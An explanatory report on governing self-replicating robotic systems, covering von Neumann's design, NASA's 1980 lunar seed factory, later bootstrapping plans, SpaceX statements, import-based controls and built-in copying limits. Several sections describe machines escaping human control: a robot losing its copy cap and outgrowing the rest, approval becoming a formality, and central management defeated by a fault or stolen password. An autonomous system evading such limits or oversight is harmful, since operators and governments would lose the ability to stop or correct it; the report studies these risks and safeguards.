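# Governing self-replicating robots that expand without continuous human direction

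## What self-replicating robots are and why they are hard to govern

A self-replicating robotic system is a set of machines that can build working copies of itself from materials it collects, with little or no human direction. The copies can also build copies, so the number of machines grows without anyone shipping more. Engineers have proposed such systems mostly for the Moon, the asteroids and other places where every kilogram shipped from Earth is expensive and no one is there to do the work. Nobody has built a complete one. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, found that self-replicating spacecraft remained hypothetical and that the robots that came closest assembled their copies from prefabricated parts.

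The laws that would apply to self-replicating robots were written for satellites, mines, ships and research stations. How well those laws would fit depends on how the robots copy themselves and how fast.

### Von Neumann's constructor

The theory of self-replicating machines goes back to the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to know whether a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes two common reasons for thinking this impossible. The first is that machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. A car plant, for example, makes cars that can't make another car plant. The second is that a machine that works from a plan of itself seems to need a plan that includes a copy of the plan, which must include another copy, and so on without end.

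Von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), which he gave as a lecture in 1948, refutes both objections with a three-part design. He imagined the machine in a reservoir with many spare parts floating in it.

1. A is a builder. Give it a description of any machine, and it collects the parts and builds that machine.
2. B is a copier. Give it a description, and it makes a second one without carrying it out.
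3. C is a controller. It has A build the machine in the description, has B copy the description, and puts that copy inside the new machine. Its last job is to separate the new machine from the old and "turn it loose".

If A, B and C are given a description of themselves, they produce another A, B and C containing the same description, ready to repeat the process. The description does not have to contain itself, because A follows it as instructions and B copies it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of the field, treats this double use as the fundamental point of the design. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write the building step as I_b + M_a → M_b, meaning that machine a, given the instructions for machine b, produces b. In self-replication, b has the same design as a, and the instructions are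 copied as well.

The description can also include another machine, which von Neumann labelled F, so that the system builds F as well as copies of itself. This version is economically interesting because a factory could make solar panels, for example, as well as more factories. If an error changes the part of the description that covers F, the machine still reproduces, and all its later descendants make the altered product. Von Neumann compared this to a non-lethal mutation in a living thing. An operator who discovers such an error ten years later has to reach every machine that inherited it.

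This was a result about logic. The reservoir supplied finished components of about a dozen kinds, and Taylor and Dorin note that the design did not provide for fuel or for maintaining itself against damage. Von Neumann's more rigorous version, a pattern of some 200,000 cells on a grid, was published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed. The first computer implementation followed in 1995.

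### From the theory to a factory

A robot has much less to do to replicate itself when finished components are within reach. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. In a 1967 article, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for the raw materials, energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts that a system needs from outside. He thought that the more elaborate the frame, the less autonomous the machine, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *More Recent Developments*.

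Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own parts, by mass, that a system can make without imports. Borgue and Hein sketched a small probe that could copy about 70% of its mass and would bring its microchips and other microelectronics from Earth. The remaining 30% would have to be supplied for every copy, so going from one such probe to 1,024 would require sending parts equal in mass to about 307 complete probes. Closure matters to regulators as much as to engineers because whoever sends the parts can also stop sending them.

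In 1956, the American mathematician Edward F. Moore made an early practical proposal for "artificial living plants" that would feed on air, water, soil and sunlight at the seashore. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his calculation that, with a net reproduction time of one year, there would be more than a billion plants after 30 years. In the same proposal, Moore wrote that people could not let the plants reproduce indefinitely because they would soon fill the oceans and the continents. He suggested building in a tendency to migrate to places where people could harvest them.

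In 1980, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center turned the abstract theory into a systems-engineering problem. *Self-replicating systems* covers the mathematics of growth, an analysis of closure and a 20-year programme of development and demonstration. A NASA summer study that year, with proceedings edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, proposed a factory on the Moon that would build more factories from lunar soil.

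More recent work has focused on individual parts. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery (2017) describes the constructor as a general-purpose automated factory with 3D printers and supporting robots, and treats electric motors and electronics as the two most important things it must be able to print. His group had made motors with some printed components but still assembled them by hand, and had not yet printed electronics. He expected a working prototype in about six years, but there is still no complete system.

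### One seed factory, doubling every year

Suppose a US company launches a single factory from Florida to the Moon. This is the seed factory, the unit sent from elsewhere from which all the others descend. A copy is any machine that the system builds. A machine's generation is the number of copying steps between it and the seed factory, so a copy built by a first-generation copy belongs to generation two. The company's staff set goals, such as how much metal to produce, but they do not approve each copy. Suppose also, generously, that closure is complete and nothing breaks.

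The doubling time is the time in which the system doubles its number of machines or its productive mass. If N0 is the number of machines at the start and T is the doubling time, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

For the lunar company N0 is 1 and T is one year.

| Years since copying began | Machines | Copies built in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 |
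| 15 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |

Half the machines are always less than one doubling time old. The number of generations also grows quickly. If every machine builds one copy a year, then after ten years the seed factory will have built only 10 of the 1,023 copies itself. Another 252 will be fifth-generation copies, and one will be a tenth-generation copy.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With a doubling time of two years, the company has 32 machines after a decade instead of 1,024. Freitas and Gilbreath allow a year for setup before copying starts and count two calendar years for each working year, so their factory reaches 1,024 units only in calendar year 22. Ellery gets on the order of a million units within six years from six-month generations, but he assumes that each machine produces two offspring per generation, so the population triples each time.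 Doubling and tripling are both exponential growth, but twelve triplings give 531,441 machines, more than a hundred times the 4,096 from twelve doublings.

None of these curves can continue forever, because ore, sunlight and level ground run out, and machines surrounded by others have no room to build. The formula is best treated as a model of the early years, before those limits slow growth. In those years a government could also still act while the numbers were small. No one has measured a doubling time for a machine that mines its own materials, so the one-year figure is a working assumption, not a forecast.

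### Robots and computer worms

Programs have been copying themselves for decades. Taylor and Dorin call this "logical" self-reproduction and distinguish it from the physical kind. One of their examples is Tierra, a system from the early 1990s in which small programs competed for memory and processor time, and some evolved into parasites on other programs. Another is the Internet worm that Robert Morris released in November 1988, which did widespread damage.

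A computer worm can spread far faster than any factory, but only to computers that are already built, powered and connected, and their owners can patch them or shut them down. A lunar seed factory makes new hardware out of the ground, and each copy takes up land, ore and sunlight that others might want. The two problems overlap because every physical copy carries its parent's software, including any faults. Still, the spread of programs between computers raises questions of network security and computer crime, which are separate from who may dig where and who pays for a collision.

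### Permission for one machine

The lunar company asks for permission once, before launch. Officials can inspect the seed factory, review its software and ask where it will land. Ten years later, 1,024 machines are at work. All but the original were built on the Moon without a manager ordering each one, and no official has seen them.

Like self-replicating robots, ordinary companies can outgrow their permits, and regulators already license constellations of thousands of satellites in a single decision. But a constellation's application specifies the number of satellites, and each one still needs a manufacturer, a buyer and a launch provider. Any of them can refuse, as can a bank or an insurer. Full closure, where a system makes all its own parts, removes nearly all of these chances to refuse. Partial closure keeps some of them, and a system that needs chips from Earth for every copy is much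 more like an ordinary supply business, with ordinary points of control. The difficulty of governing these robots therefore depends heavily on how much of itself a system can make, which nobody yet knows.

The machines spread as well as multiply because they have to move towards fresh soil and good light. Within a decade, the site that officials examined may be a small corner of the operation, and the operation's edge may be next to another country's base. The machines may also carry on with the last goals they received if the company running them goes bankrupt or loses the radio link. A mine on Earth stops when the company can no longer pay wages and fuel bills, but a system that collects its own energy and materials has no such bills.

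Having a person approve each copy becomes impractical as the number of copies grows. On the Moon, distance is no obstacle, since a radio signal gets there in a little over a second. In the tenth year the company would have 512 approvals to make, about ten a week, which a small committee could manage. In the twentieth year it would have 524,288, about one a minute, day and night. Approval at that rate would be a formality, and the company would almost certainly move to approving batches, or total numbers, or nothing. For a probe at another star, distance alone rules out human approval. Hein and Baxter point out that signals take years each way, so the machine has to decide for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath, discussing self-reproducing probes, call the difficulty of tracking and controlling a growing population "staggering". Part of their remedy is a chain of command in which each probe communicates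 directly only with its parent and its offspring. An order to stop would then have to pass through every generation to reach the youngest machines, which are the most numerous.

Timing makes all of this worse. If the machines double every year and governments notice a problem when there are 1,024 of them, there will be 32,768 by the time governments agree on a rule five years later. But if governments write the rule before anyone has built a seed factory, they have to rely on guesses about closure and doubling time, and the guesses in the literature differ widely.

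No treaty contains a rule made for machines that build machines. The ones that bear on the problem are these:

- Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, States bear responsibility for what their companies do in space, and no nation may appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body.
- Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the States behind a launch are liable for damage that their space object causes.
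- Under the Registration Convention of 1975, a launching State enters its space objects in a register.
- The Moon Agreement of 1979, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined, provides for an international regime over lunar resources once mining is about to become feasible.
- Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, an international authority controls mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.
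- The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, and its environmental protocol of 1991 prohibits commercial mining there.

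## NASA's 1980 lunar factory and SpaceX's plans for the Moon

NASA's 1980 summer study produced what is still the classic design for a lunar seed factory. Engineers who want a smaller seed and those who doubt the idea both still base their arguments on its numbers.

### The 100-tonne factory

Freitas and Gilbreath describe a 100-tonne seed factory, very roughly the mass four Apollo missions could have landed. Its robots would spend a year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across, which would then grow outwards. Five paving robots would melt levelled soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots, essentially front loaders, would dig a circular pit around the floor, haul the soil into the factory, and dump the slag along the pit's inner edge for the pavers to build over later. A chemical plant would separate the soil into elements, partly with hydrofluoric acid.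 Other machines would cast metal and basalt, trim the parts with lasers and assemble them, all under a canopy of solar cells.

The team estimated the mass and power of each part of the seed:

| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Solar canopy | 22 | – |
| Casting and machining | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
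| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | 40 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Fixed assembly robots, warehouse, transport | 2.1–3.2 | 16–36 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 | – |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

Most of the uncertainty about the factory's power demand comes from the chemical plant, for which the high estimate is almost thirty times the low one. The team's nominal figure for the whole factory was 1.7 megawatts.

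The team chose the 100-tonne figure partly for convenience. NASA could plausibly launch that much, and a former NASA administrator had already used the figure in speeches. It also fell between earlier estimates for partly self-replicating lunar factories (15 to 107 tonnes) and for an interstellar seed (433 tonnes). The team also assumed the one-year copying time, then checked that a plant of about this size could produce 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a shorter account of the same design, call the component figures "only crude estimates".

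The projected output depends on how the factories cooperate. If each one builds its own copy, there are 512 factories after ten working years, producing 51,200 tonnes a year. The study's more spectacular figures, about a million tonnes a year after ten years and about 4 billion after 18, come from a second model in which all the factories work together on the next copy. Two factories finish a copy in half a year, three in a third of a year, and so on, so the time to reach N factories is

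T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N this sum is close to ln N + 0.58, so the number of factories grows about 2.7-fold every year instead of doubling. After ten years there are 12,367. In the model, factories spend no time moving parts to one another or waiting for them, which becomes less believable as the site spreads. These are working years, each of which takes two calendar years.

### The parts it would import

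The team used the term "vitamin parts" for items that are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. It cited earlier studies of space manufacturing that had reached 90–96% closure, but only for factories that did not copy themselves.

For its own design, the team calculated whether lunar soil contains the right elements. For any element n,

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

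where O_n is the element's share of the finished machine, I_n is its share of the soil, and E_n is the fraction that the plant manages to extract, which the team set at 93%. R_n is then the number of kilograms of soil that the factory has to process for each kilogram of machine. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the lunar maria, the dark plains, so a machine that is half iron needs only about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up 14 parts per million. A machine that is just 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms.

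The scarcest element therefore determines how much soil the robots have to dig. The team's factory used only 18 elements and reached full closure at 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A machine with the mix of 84 elements that American industry consumes would need 2,984 kilograms. In every case the team tried, closure passed 90% at between 2 and 14 kilograms. Since the last few per cent required so much more soil, Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might make more sense to stop at 90–95% and import the rest.

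This calculation counts only elements. The Moon has plenty of silicon, but turning silicon into a working processor takes machinery that the calculation ignores.

### A smaller seed that builds cruder machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan, first published in 2013, that lands much less hardware and takes longer to become independent. The first set of equipment, 7.7 tonnes in all, includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It turns 20 kilograms of soil an hour into 4 kilograms of parts, using 64 kilowatts.

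That is too little to make a copy of the set, so the machines build a second generation of crude equipment from poor alloys, 2.5 times as heavy as the Earth-made versions. Metzger and colleagues compare this equipment to the machinery of the 1700s. They want later generations to advance gradually to present-day technology, with designs and hard-to-make parts coming from Earth.

| Generation | Electronics | Operation |
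|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines come from Earth | People, remotely or from a lunar outpost |
| 2 | Boxes of electronics come from Earth | People, remotely |
| 3 | 90% made on the Moon, chips from Earth | People, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | 95% made on the Moon; robots build chip-making machines | Robots, closely supervised |
| 5 | 99% made on the Moon, including chips | Robots, loosely supervised |
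| 6 | All made on the Moon | Robots, almost entirely on their own |

The paper avoids the term "self-replicator", partly because the equipment does not stay together as one set that copies itself. This difference matters more to engineers than to regulators, because machines would still be making more machines with less and less human direction.

Metzger and colleagues modelled two versions of the operation. The full-speed version needs 41 tonnes from Earth and could end with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. The half-speed version needs only 12 tonnes over about 20 years and finishes with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. It can then start growing quickly, about eight years behind the faster version.

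The results depend heavily on the inputs. Commercial 3D printers of the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At that rate, each generation could take ten years to build the next. The two-year generations in the main version require about 0.5 kilograms an hour, which the authors hoped to reach by casting many parts in moulds. If the solar panels get sunlight 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth falls by more than a factor of ten. If the robots assemble things three times more slowly and the schedule stays the same, the mass sent from Earth rises from 41 to 83 tonnes.

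The cost is also uncertain. Metzger and colleagues estimated that launching the 12-tonne version would cost about $0.5 billion, compared with $4 billion for a 100-tonne seed. These figures cover only the trip to low Earth orbit, not the landing, the technology development or the staff who would operate the robots from Earth. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates more broadly that a lunar outpost and the development of the industrial hardware would together take less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station partners.

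### Printed motors and a 70% probe

The 1980 team proposed working up to a full factory in four stages. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts. The copy then has to do the same, which the team called the "fertility test". In the second, the robot also makes something useful. In the third, it gets only metal bars, sheets and ingots and has to make every part itself. In the fourth, it gets only soil and ore.

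In 2020, Borgue and Hein surveyed robots built from prefabricated parts, which were still at the first stage. Ellery's motors, which are partly printed and assembled by hand, are one part of the third stage.

Borgue and Hein's probe, which would copy 70% of its mass, shows why electronics are so difficult to make. The probe has to weigh less than 100 kilograms. It can carry a small printer that extrudes metal-filled filament to make structural parts, because that printer weighs less than 20 kilograms. The printers then available for solar cells and electronics weighed more than 100 kilograms each, so a single one would put the probe over its mass limit.

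They also thought AI systems were too weak to run large mining and manufacturing operations, and left some of the probe's navigation to people on Earth. Their judgement of AI is probably now the most outdated part of the 2020 paper.

Ellery argues for continuing the work because self-replication would make affordable some projects that now cost too much, including asteroid mining, space-based geoengineering and missions to Saturn's moon Enceladus. The argument is reasonable if the machine works, but it is little help in judging how hard it is to make the first motor from lunar soil.

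### Furnaces, insulation and chips

Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a background in industrial process engineering, thinks this step is the hardest part of the problem. He raises four objections in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). He is writing about interstellar probes that mine asteroids, so some of the objections apply to the Moon better than others.

One of these problems, the ageing of materials over voyages of tens of thousands of years, does not apply to the Moon. Another is concentrating ore. Plants on Earth do this with the help of gravity, water and air, and an asteroid has almost none of these. The Moon has about a sixth of Earth's gravity, so separating heavy grains from light ones should be easier there than on an asteroid. But lunar soil is full of the fine, clinging, electrically charged dust that Marinko expects to spoil magnetic and electrostatic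 separation.

Marinko's point about furnaces applies fully here. A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, and making that lining requires a furnace. The 1980 design includes a high-temperature kiln for such materials, along with several 30-kilowatt solar furnaces. But Marinko complains that this kind of plan goes no further than a diagram of boxes and arrows. He asks for a process flowsheet that accounts for every input and waste stream, and he knows of no study that has worked one out for furnace linings made from raw soil.

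The remaining objection is about closure. Marinko says the NASA study assumed 90–96%, which is slightly unfair because the team was quoting earlier studies of factories that did not replicate. If anything, the correction helps his argument, since the range never described a self-replicating factory. His main point is that the missing few per cent contain the hardest items to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and even the insulation on wires. Nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil and gas.

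Insulation is a direct problem for Ellery, because a conventional electric motor consists largely of insulated wire coils. The older designs include two possible solutions. The 1980 factory wraps aluminium wire in thread spun from basalt, and Metzger and colleagues would make plastics from carbon compounds in the ice at the lunar poles. Marinko accepts that glass fibre and ceramics can insulate wire, but considers them heavy and brittle and says that applying them to fine wire takes an entirely different production process. Someone could settle this fairly cheaply by winding a motor with basalt-insulated wire made from simulated lunar soil and running it until it fails.

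Marinko and Ellery can both be right, since Ellery is mostly asking what a working system would be worth, and Marinko is asking whether anyone can close the last gaps in one. Marinko does not think physics rules this out. His view of chips is close to that of the designers. The NASA team listed microelectronics as a likely import, Borgue and Hein's design brings them from Earth, and Metzger and colleagues postponed making them until the fifth generation. The first machines a government has to deal with will very probably depend on chips from Earth.

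### Musk's statements in 2026

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, now talks about self-replication as a plan. In February 2026 he claimed that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be the first von Neumann machine, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (2026). In June, Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft, and Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first one.

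Taken literally, this leaves out the furnaces, the casting equipment and the chemical plant, which is potentially the heaviest item in the 1980 design. Humanoid robots could presumably build and run those too, but then the self-replicating system would be the whole industrial site, with Optimus as its workforce.

The lunar plan is more specific. Musk first described it in a February blog post announcing that SpaceX was buying xAI, his AI company, and repeated it on SpaceX's first quarterly earnings call on 4 August. Wall (2026) reports in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* that SpaceX would land "a lot of tonnage" there and use robots to help build factories. The factories would make AI satellites called Starmind, though SpaceX first wants a million of these in Earth orbit. An electromagnetic launcher, also built with robots, would send the lunar-made satellites into space.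 Musk thought the operation could outgrow Earth's economy a thousandfold, or perhaps even a millionfold, measured by the "intelligence launched to space".

Musk told investors that SpaceX would build satellite factories on the Moon "faster than you think". Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, reports no date or budget for the factories and notes that Musk does not always meet his timelines. Musk gave no details of the robots either, though Wall presumes that he means Optimus. SpaceX's space business had lost $542 million in the quarter and its AI business $1.257 billion, and Starship, the reusable rocket that would carry the cargo, was still making test flights. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that manufacturing on the Moon was sensible, mainly because launching satellites from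 there takes less fuel.

A factory can make satellites without making more factories. Musk spoke of producing solar panels and radiators on the Moon. These parts are bulky and fairly simple, and a satellite could combine them with processors from Earth. If people also ship every robot and machine tool from Earth, SpaceX would have an ordinary industrial plant. It would become a self-replicating robotic system only when the robots started to make robots and machine tools as well. A licensing authority would want to know about that step in advance, but it is unclear from these statements whether or when SpaceX intends to take it.

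### Imports as a point of control

If the first systems do depend on parts from Earth, the amounts are easy to estimate. Suppose that the lunar company from the previous section uses factories of 100 tonnes and doubles their number every year. It builds 2^(k−1) copies in year k. If c is the closure, the company must import

(1 − c) × 100 tonnes × 2^(k−1)

in that year.

| Year | Copies built | Imports at 90% closure (tonnes) | Imports at 99% closure (tonnes) |
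|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 160 | 16 |
| 10 | 512 | 5,120 | 512 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 163,840 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 5,242,880 | 524,288 |

Raising closure from 90% to 99% cuts imports to a tenth, but they still double every year, so they return to their earlier level in a little over three years. Reaching 99.9% adds about three more years, and only full closure ends the imports. Metzger and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where even the computer chips eventually became too expensive to launch.

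This gives governments a way to limit the factory's growth. At 99% closure, someone on Earth has to buy, load and launch 512 tonnes of parts in the tenth year, the mass of five complete seed factories. Officials can count those shipments and block them without inspecting anything on the Moon. They could also focus on chips, because electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of the 7.7 tonnes in Metzger's first set of equipment, and the rest is useless without them.

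Stopping the shipments would stop the growth, but the machines already on the Moon would keep working until their imported parts wore out. The company could also stockpile imported parts. At 99% closure, one delivery of 100 tonnes contains enough of them for 100 copies, which would allow the machines to keep doubling for six years. A rule based on the number of launches might not prevent this, so it would also have to cover parts stored on the Moon.

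Cheaper launches would weaken the control in another way. Kovac quotes Musk as saying that Starship will one day carry more than a million tonnes to orbit, and ultimately perhaps 10 million a year. Metzger's rule of thumb is that landing one tonne near the lunar poles requires putting four into low Earth orbit, so a million tonnes in orbit would put 250,000 on the Moon. At 90% closure, that would supply 25,000 new factories, more than the company builds in its fifteenth year. Launch capacity alone would then no longer limit growth, and a government that wanted to limit it would have to refuse permission.

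The operator has a strong reason to eliminate the imports, because they are its fastest-growing cost. Metzger and colleagues designed their plan to do this. Their robots start building chip-making machines in the fourth generation, and imports end in the sixth, by which time the robots also run almost without supervision. A government that wanted to be able to slow or stop the robots' expansion by withholding chips would have to decide before then.

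## Limits on copying built into the machine

Once a system can make all its own parts, nobody can slow it by holding back shipments, so any limit has to be built into the machines. Engineers have proposed counters that run down as the machines copy themselves, and design rules that keep a machine dependent on something it cannot make or find.

### A counter that runs out

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, models the counter on telomeres, the long stretches of repeated DNA that end human chromosomes and carry no genes. A dividing cell cannot copy the end of the strand, so each division shortens the telomere by 50 to 200 letters. Telomeres are at most 10,000 to 15,000 letters long, and the cell stops dividing when they shrink to 4,000 to 6,000. Most human cells can therefore divide only about 50 times, a maximum called the Hayflick limit.

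Ellery's machine keeps its building instructions in magnetic core memory, an old technology in which each bit is the magnetisation of a tiny ring. This memory withstands radiation well, and he thinks the machine could make it from lunar materials. Attached to it is a tail of blank cells, one for each permitted round of copying. A round has four steps:

1. The parent removes one cell from its own tail.
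2. A second counter controls how many copies the parent makes in the round, normally two.
3. The parent builds a blank memory for the copy, with the same shortened tail.
4. The parent copies its instructions into that memory.

Copying stops when the tail is gone. Ellery prefers physically removing a cell to changing a number in software because he considers removal more robust. If each machine makes two copies per round, the population triples every round and reaches 3^13, or about 1.6 million machines, after 13 rounds.

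Shortening the parent's tail as well as the copy's limits the total number of machines. Suppose that the lunar company, whose machines each build one copy a year, uses tails of ten cells. Under Ellery's scheme, copying ends after ten years with 1,024 machines. If only the copies get shorter tails, the seed factory can keep building first-generation copies forever, and they can keep building second-generation ones. No machine is ever more than ten generations from the seed factory, so a rule that capped only the number of generations would allow this growth. After 20 years there would be 616,666 machines, compared with 1,048,576 with no limit.

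Another solution is to limit how many copies each machine makes in its lifetime. If every machine makes r copies and then stops, and the last permitted generation is g, the total is

1 + r + r² + … + r^g

| Copies per machine | Total with a cap of 10 generations | Total with a cap of 13 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 2,047 | 16,383 |
| 3 | 88,573 | 2,391,484 |

If each machine can make two copies and copying stops after 13 generations, allowing one more generation roughly doubles the total number of machines, while allowing each machine a third copy multiplies the total by about 146.

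Ellery also considers the number of copies the weak point, but for a mechanical reason. The machine needs an additional device to count to two, and if that device fails, the machine may go on copying without limit. He compares this to cancer. In 85–90% of human tumours, the enzyme telomerase is active and rebuilds the telomeres, so the cells keep dividing.

Ellery's last safeguard is a computer virus, stored in the machine's memory, that activates if a parent starts a third copy in one round. The virus would disable the neural networks that control the machine. Setting all their connection weights to zero would be simple, but metal whiskers can grow between the severed parts of a circuit and reconnect them. Ellery therefore suggests changing the weights so that each network outputs only its own weights, which would leave the machine unable to build anything.

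### One failure in a million copies

If each copy has an independent chance p of losing its cap, the chance that at least one of N copies loses it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a million copies, this gives:

| Chance that a given copy loses its cap | Chance that at least one in a million does |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% |
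| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |

A part that fails once in a million uses would be excellent in most machinery, but in a large population of self-replicating robots it would probably let at least one robot exceed its copying limit.

Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, propose protecting the instructions with error-correcting codes, which add check bits so that a machine can find and repair mistakes. For critical functions such as the generation limit, they also suggest storing several versions and using whichever the majority agree on. They mention using five versions, the number of computers the Space Shuttle used in this way.

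If each stored version of the counter had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three versions would be wrong about three times in a million. The chance of at least one failure in a million copies would still be 95%. With five versions, the vote would be wrong about once in 100 million times, and that chance would fall to 1%.

These figures depend on the assumption that errors occur independently. If a faulty copying head writes all five versions, it can damage them all in the same way, and a design flaw would be in every machine from the start. Ellery and Eiben aim for one wrong bit in 10^15, far stricter than the one in a billion they say space systems routinely achieve. They accept that error correction may only slow the machines' evolution, since mistakes will eventually appear if the population grows past its limit.

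### Why a machine without a cap takes over

Suppose that the lunar company sets its limit at 20 rounds, and that one of the last machines built has lost its cap. The other 1,048,575 stop copying on schedule. The faulty machine and its descendants keep doubling in number every year, and after 20 years there are as many of them as all the others combined. This is a simple case of natural selection. The faulty line catches up just by continuing to copy after the rest have stopped, even if its machines are no faster or better designed.

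A machine that has lost its cap gains no advantage, though, until it passes the point where the cap would have stopped it. Before then it builds one copy a year like the other machines, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the fault for up to 20 years.

Some ways of checking the machines would miss the lack of a cap on copying. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), part of the proceedings of NASA's 1980 summer study, suggests comparing a factory's program with those of other copies and consulting a third or fourth if they disagree. Its final test of a correct program is whether it can replicate. A program without a cap passes that test, so the machines would also need a test of whether they can stop. The paper also describes a robot with a faulty program that uses a factory's machines to build only more robots like itself, much as a virus uses a cell. A counter that ran down only when the whole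 factory copied itself would not count those robots.

Central control would avoid relying on each machine's counter. *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982) describes a group of identical factories with a shared management system that stops their growth at the planned capacity and reprograms any factory with copying errors. The factories also draw their electricity from a central supply, so an operator could presumably cut off one that did not respond. However, a single fault or a stolen password in the management system could affect every factory at once.

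### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, developed its guidelines for much smaller machines. They cover molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects with molecular precision. The institute drafted them after a workshop in Monterey in February 1999. The guidelines cite as a precedent the US guidelines on genetic engineering, which privately funded researchers had followed voluntarily.

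Version 3.7, from June 2000, says that artificial replicators must not be capable of replicating "in a natural, uncontrolled environment". It recommends several safeguards:

- The machine depends on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" that do not exist in nature.
- It needs instructions broadcast from outside in order to replicate, and in some cases to work at all.
- Its control signals run through the whole device, so that parts of it do not work separately.
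- It has a termination date.

A lunar factory is supposed to replicate in a natural environment, so it could satisfy the rule only by depending on something like the vitamins or the broadcasts. The vitamins in the guidelines are meant to keep the machines permanently dependent, unlike the 1980 factory's "vitamin parts". Ellery and Eiben propose salt as the vitamin for a lunar factory, because their machines need sodium and chlorine to make magnets, glass and silicone, and both elements are scarce on the Moon. A second control would be a central supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium near the lunar south pole, though they warn that central depots become traffic bottlenecks as the machines multiply.

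With broadcast control, the builders do not carry the instructions for making a copy but receive them step by step from a central computer. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists the advantages: the builders are simpler, the operator can quickly switch them to a new product, and none of them can work alone. If the operator went bankrupt, the machines would stop when the broadcasts did. But to limit copying, the central computer has to be outside the system that copies itself. The 1980 factory has its own central computer, and if every new factory gets one too, the broadcasts limit the robots inside each factory but not the number of factories. The signal delay also makes the method impractical at another star.

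The rules on evolution became stricter over time. Version 3.7 only "discouraged" evolution, but it recommended encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. A machine with an ordinary blueprint, as in von Neumann's design, can inherit an error and still reproduce, whereas a single wrong bit makes a suitably encrypted blueprint unreadable, so the faulty machine has no descendants. Encryption protects the instruction to check the counter, but not necessarily the counter itself, which has to change in every round and so cannot be part of a fixed blueprint.

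Version 4 of the Foresight Institute's guidelines, issued in 2004, said that replicators should be "incapable of evolutionary change". It also told developers to avoid self-replication except in approved and controlled circumstances. By then, K. Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued that self-replicating assemblers would make molecular manufacturing needlessly inefficient and complicated, and that ordinary factories with very small tools would be enough. That argument is less convincing for the Moon, where the reason to copy a factory is to avoid shipping another one.

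*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006, version 6) distinguishes autonomous replicators from ones that depend on outside control. Jacobstein thinks responsible organisations could make the dependent kind as safe as they liked by combining several safeguards. He thinks a sophisticated group could also, with considerable difficulty, build a dangerous autonomous kind, so he wants monitoring and defences that could find and disable such machines.

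The guidelines were always voluntary. From version 4 on, companies scored their own compliance from 0 to 5 on each point. The 2004 scorecard for industry had eight points, so a company whose machines could evolve freely could give itself zero on that point and still score 35 out of 40.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector could test the seed factory's copying limits before launch. She could count the cells in the tail, shorten it to two, and see whether the machine stops after two rounds. She could also damage some of the stored counters to test the voting, or change one bit of an encrypted blueprint to check that the blueprint becomes useless. Officials could make such tests a condition of the launch licence.

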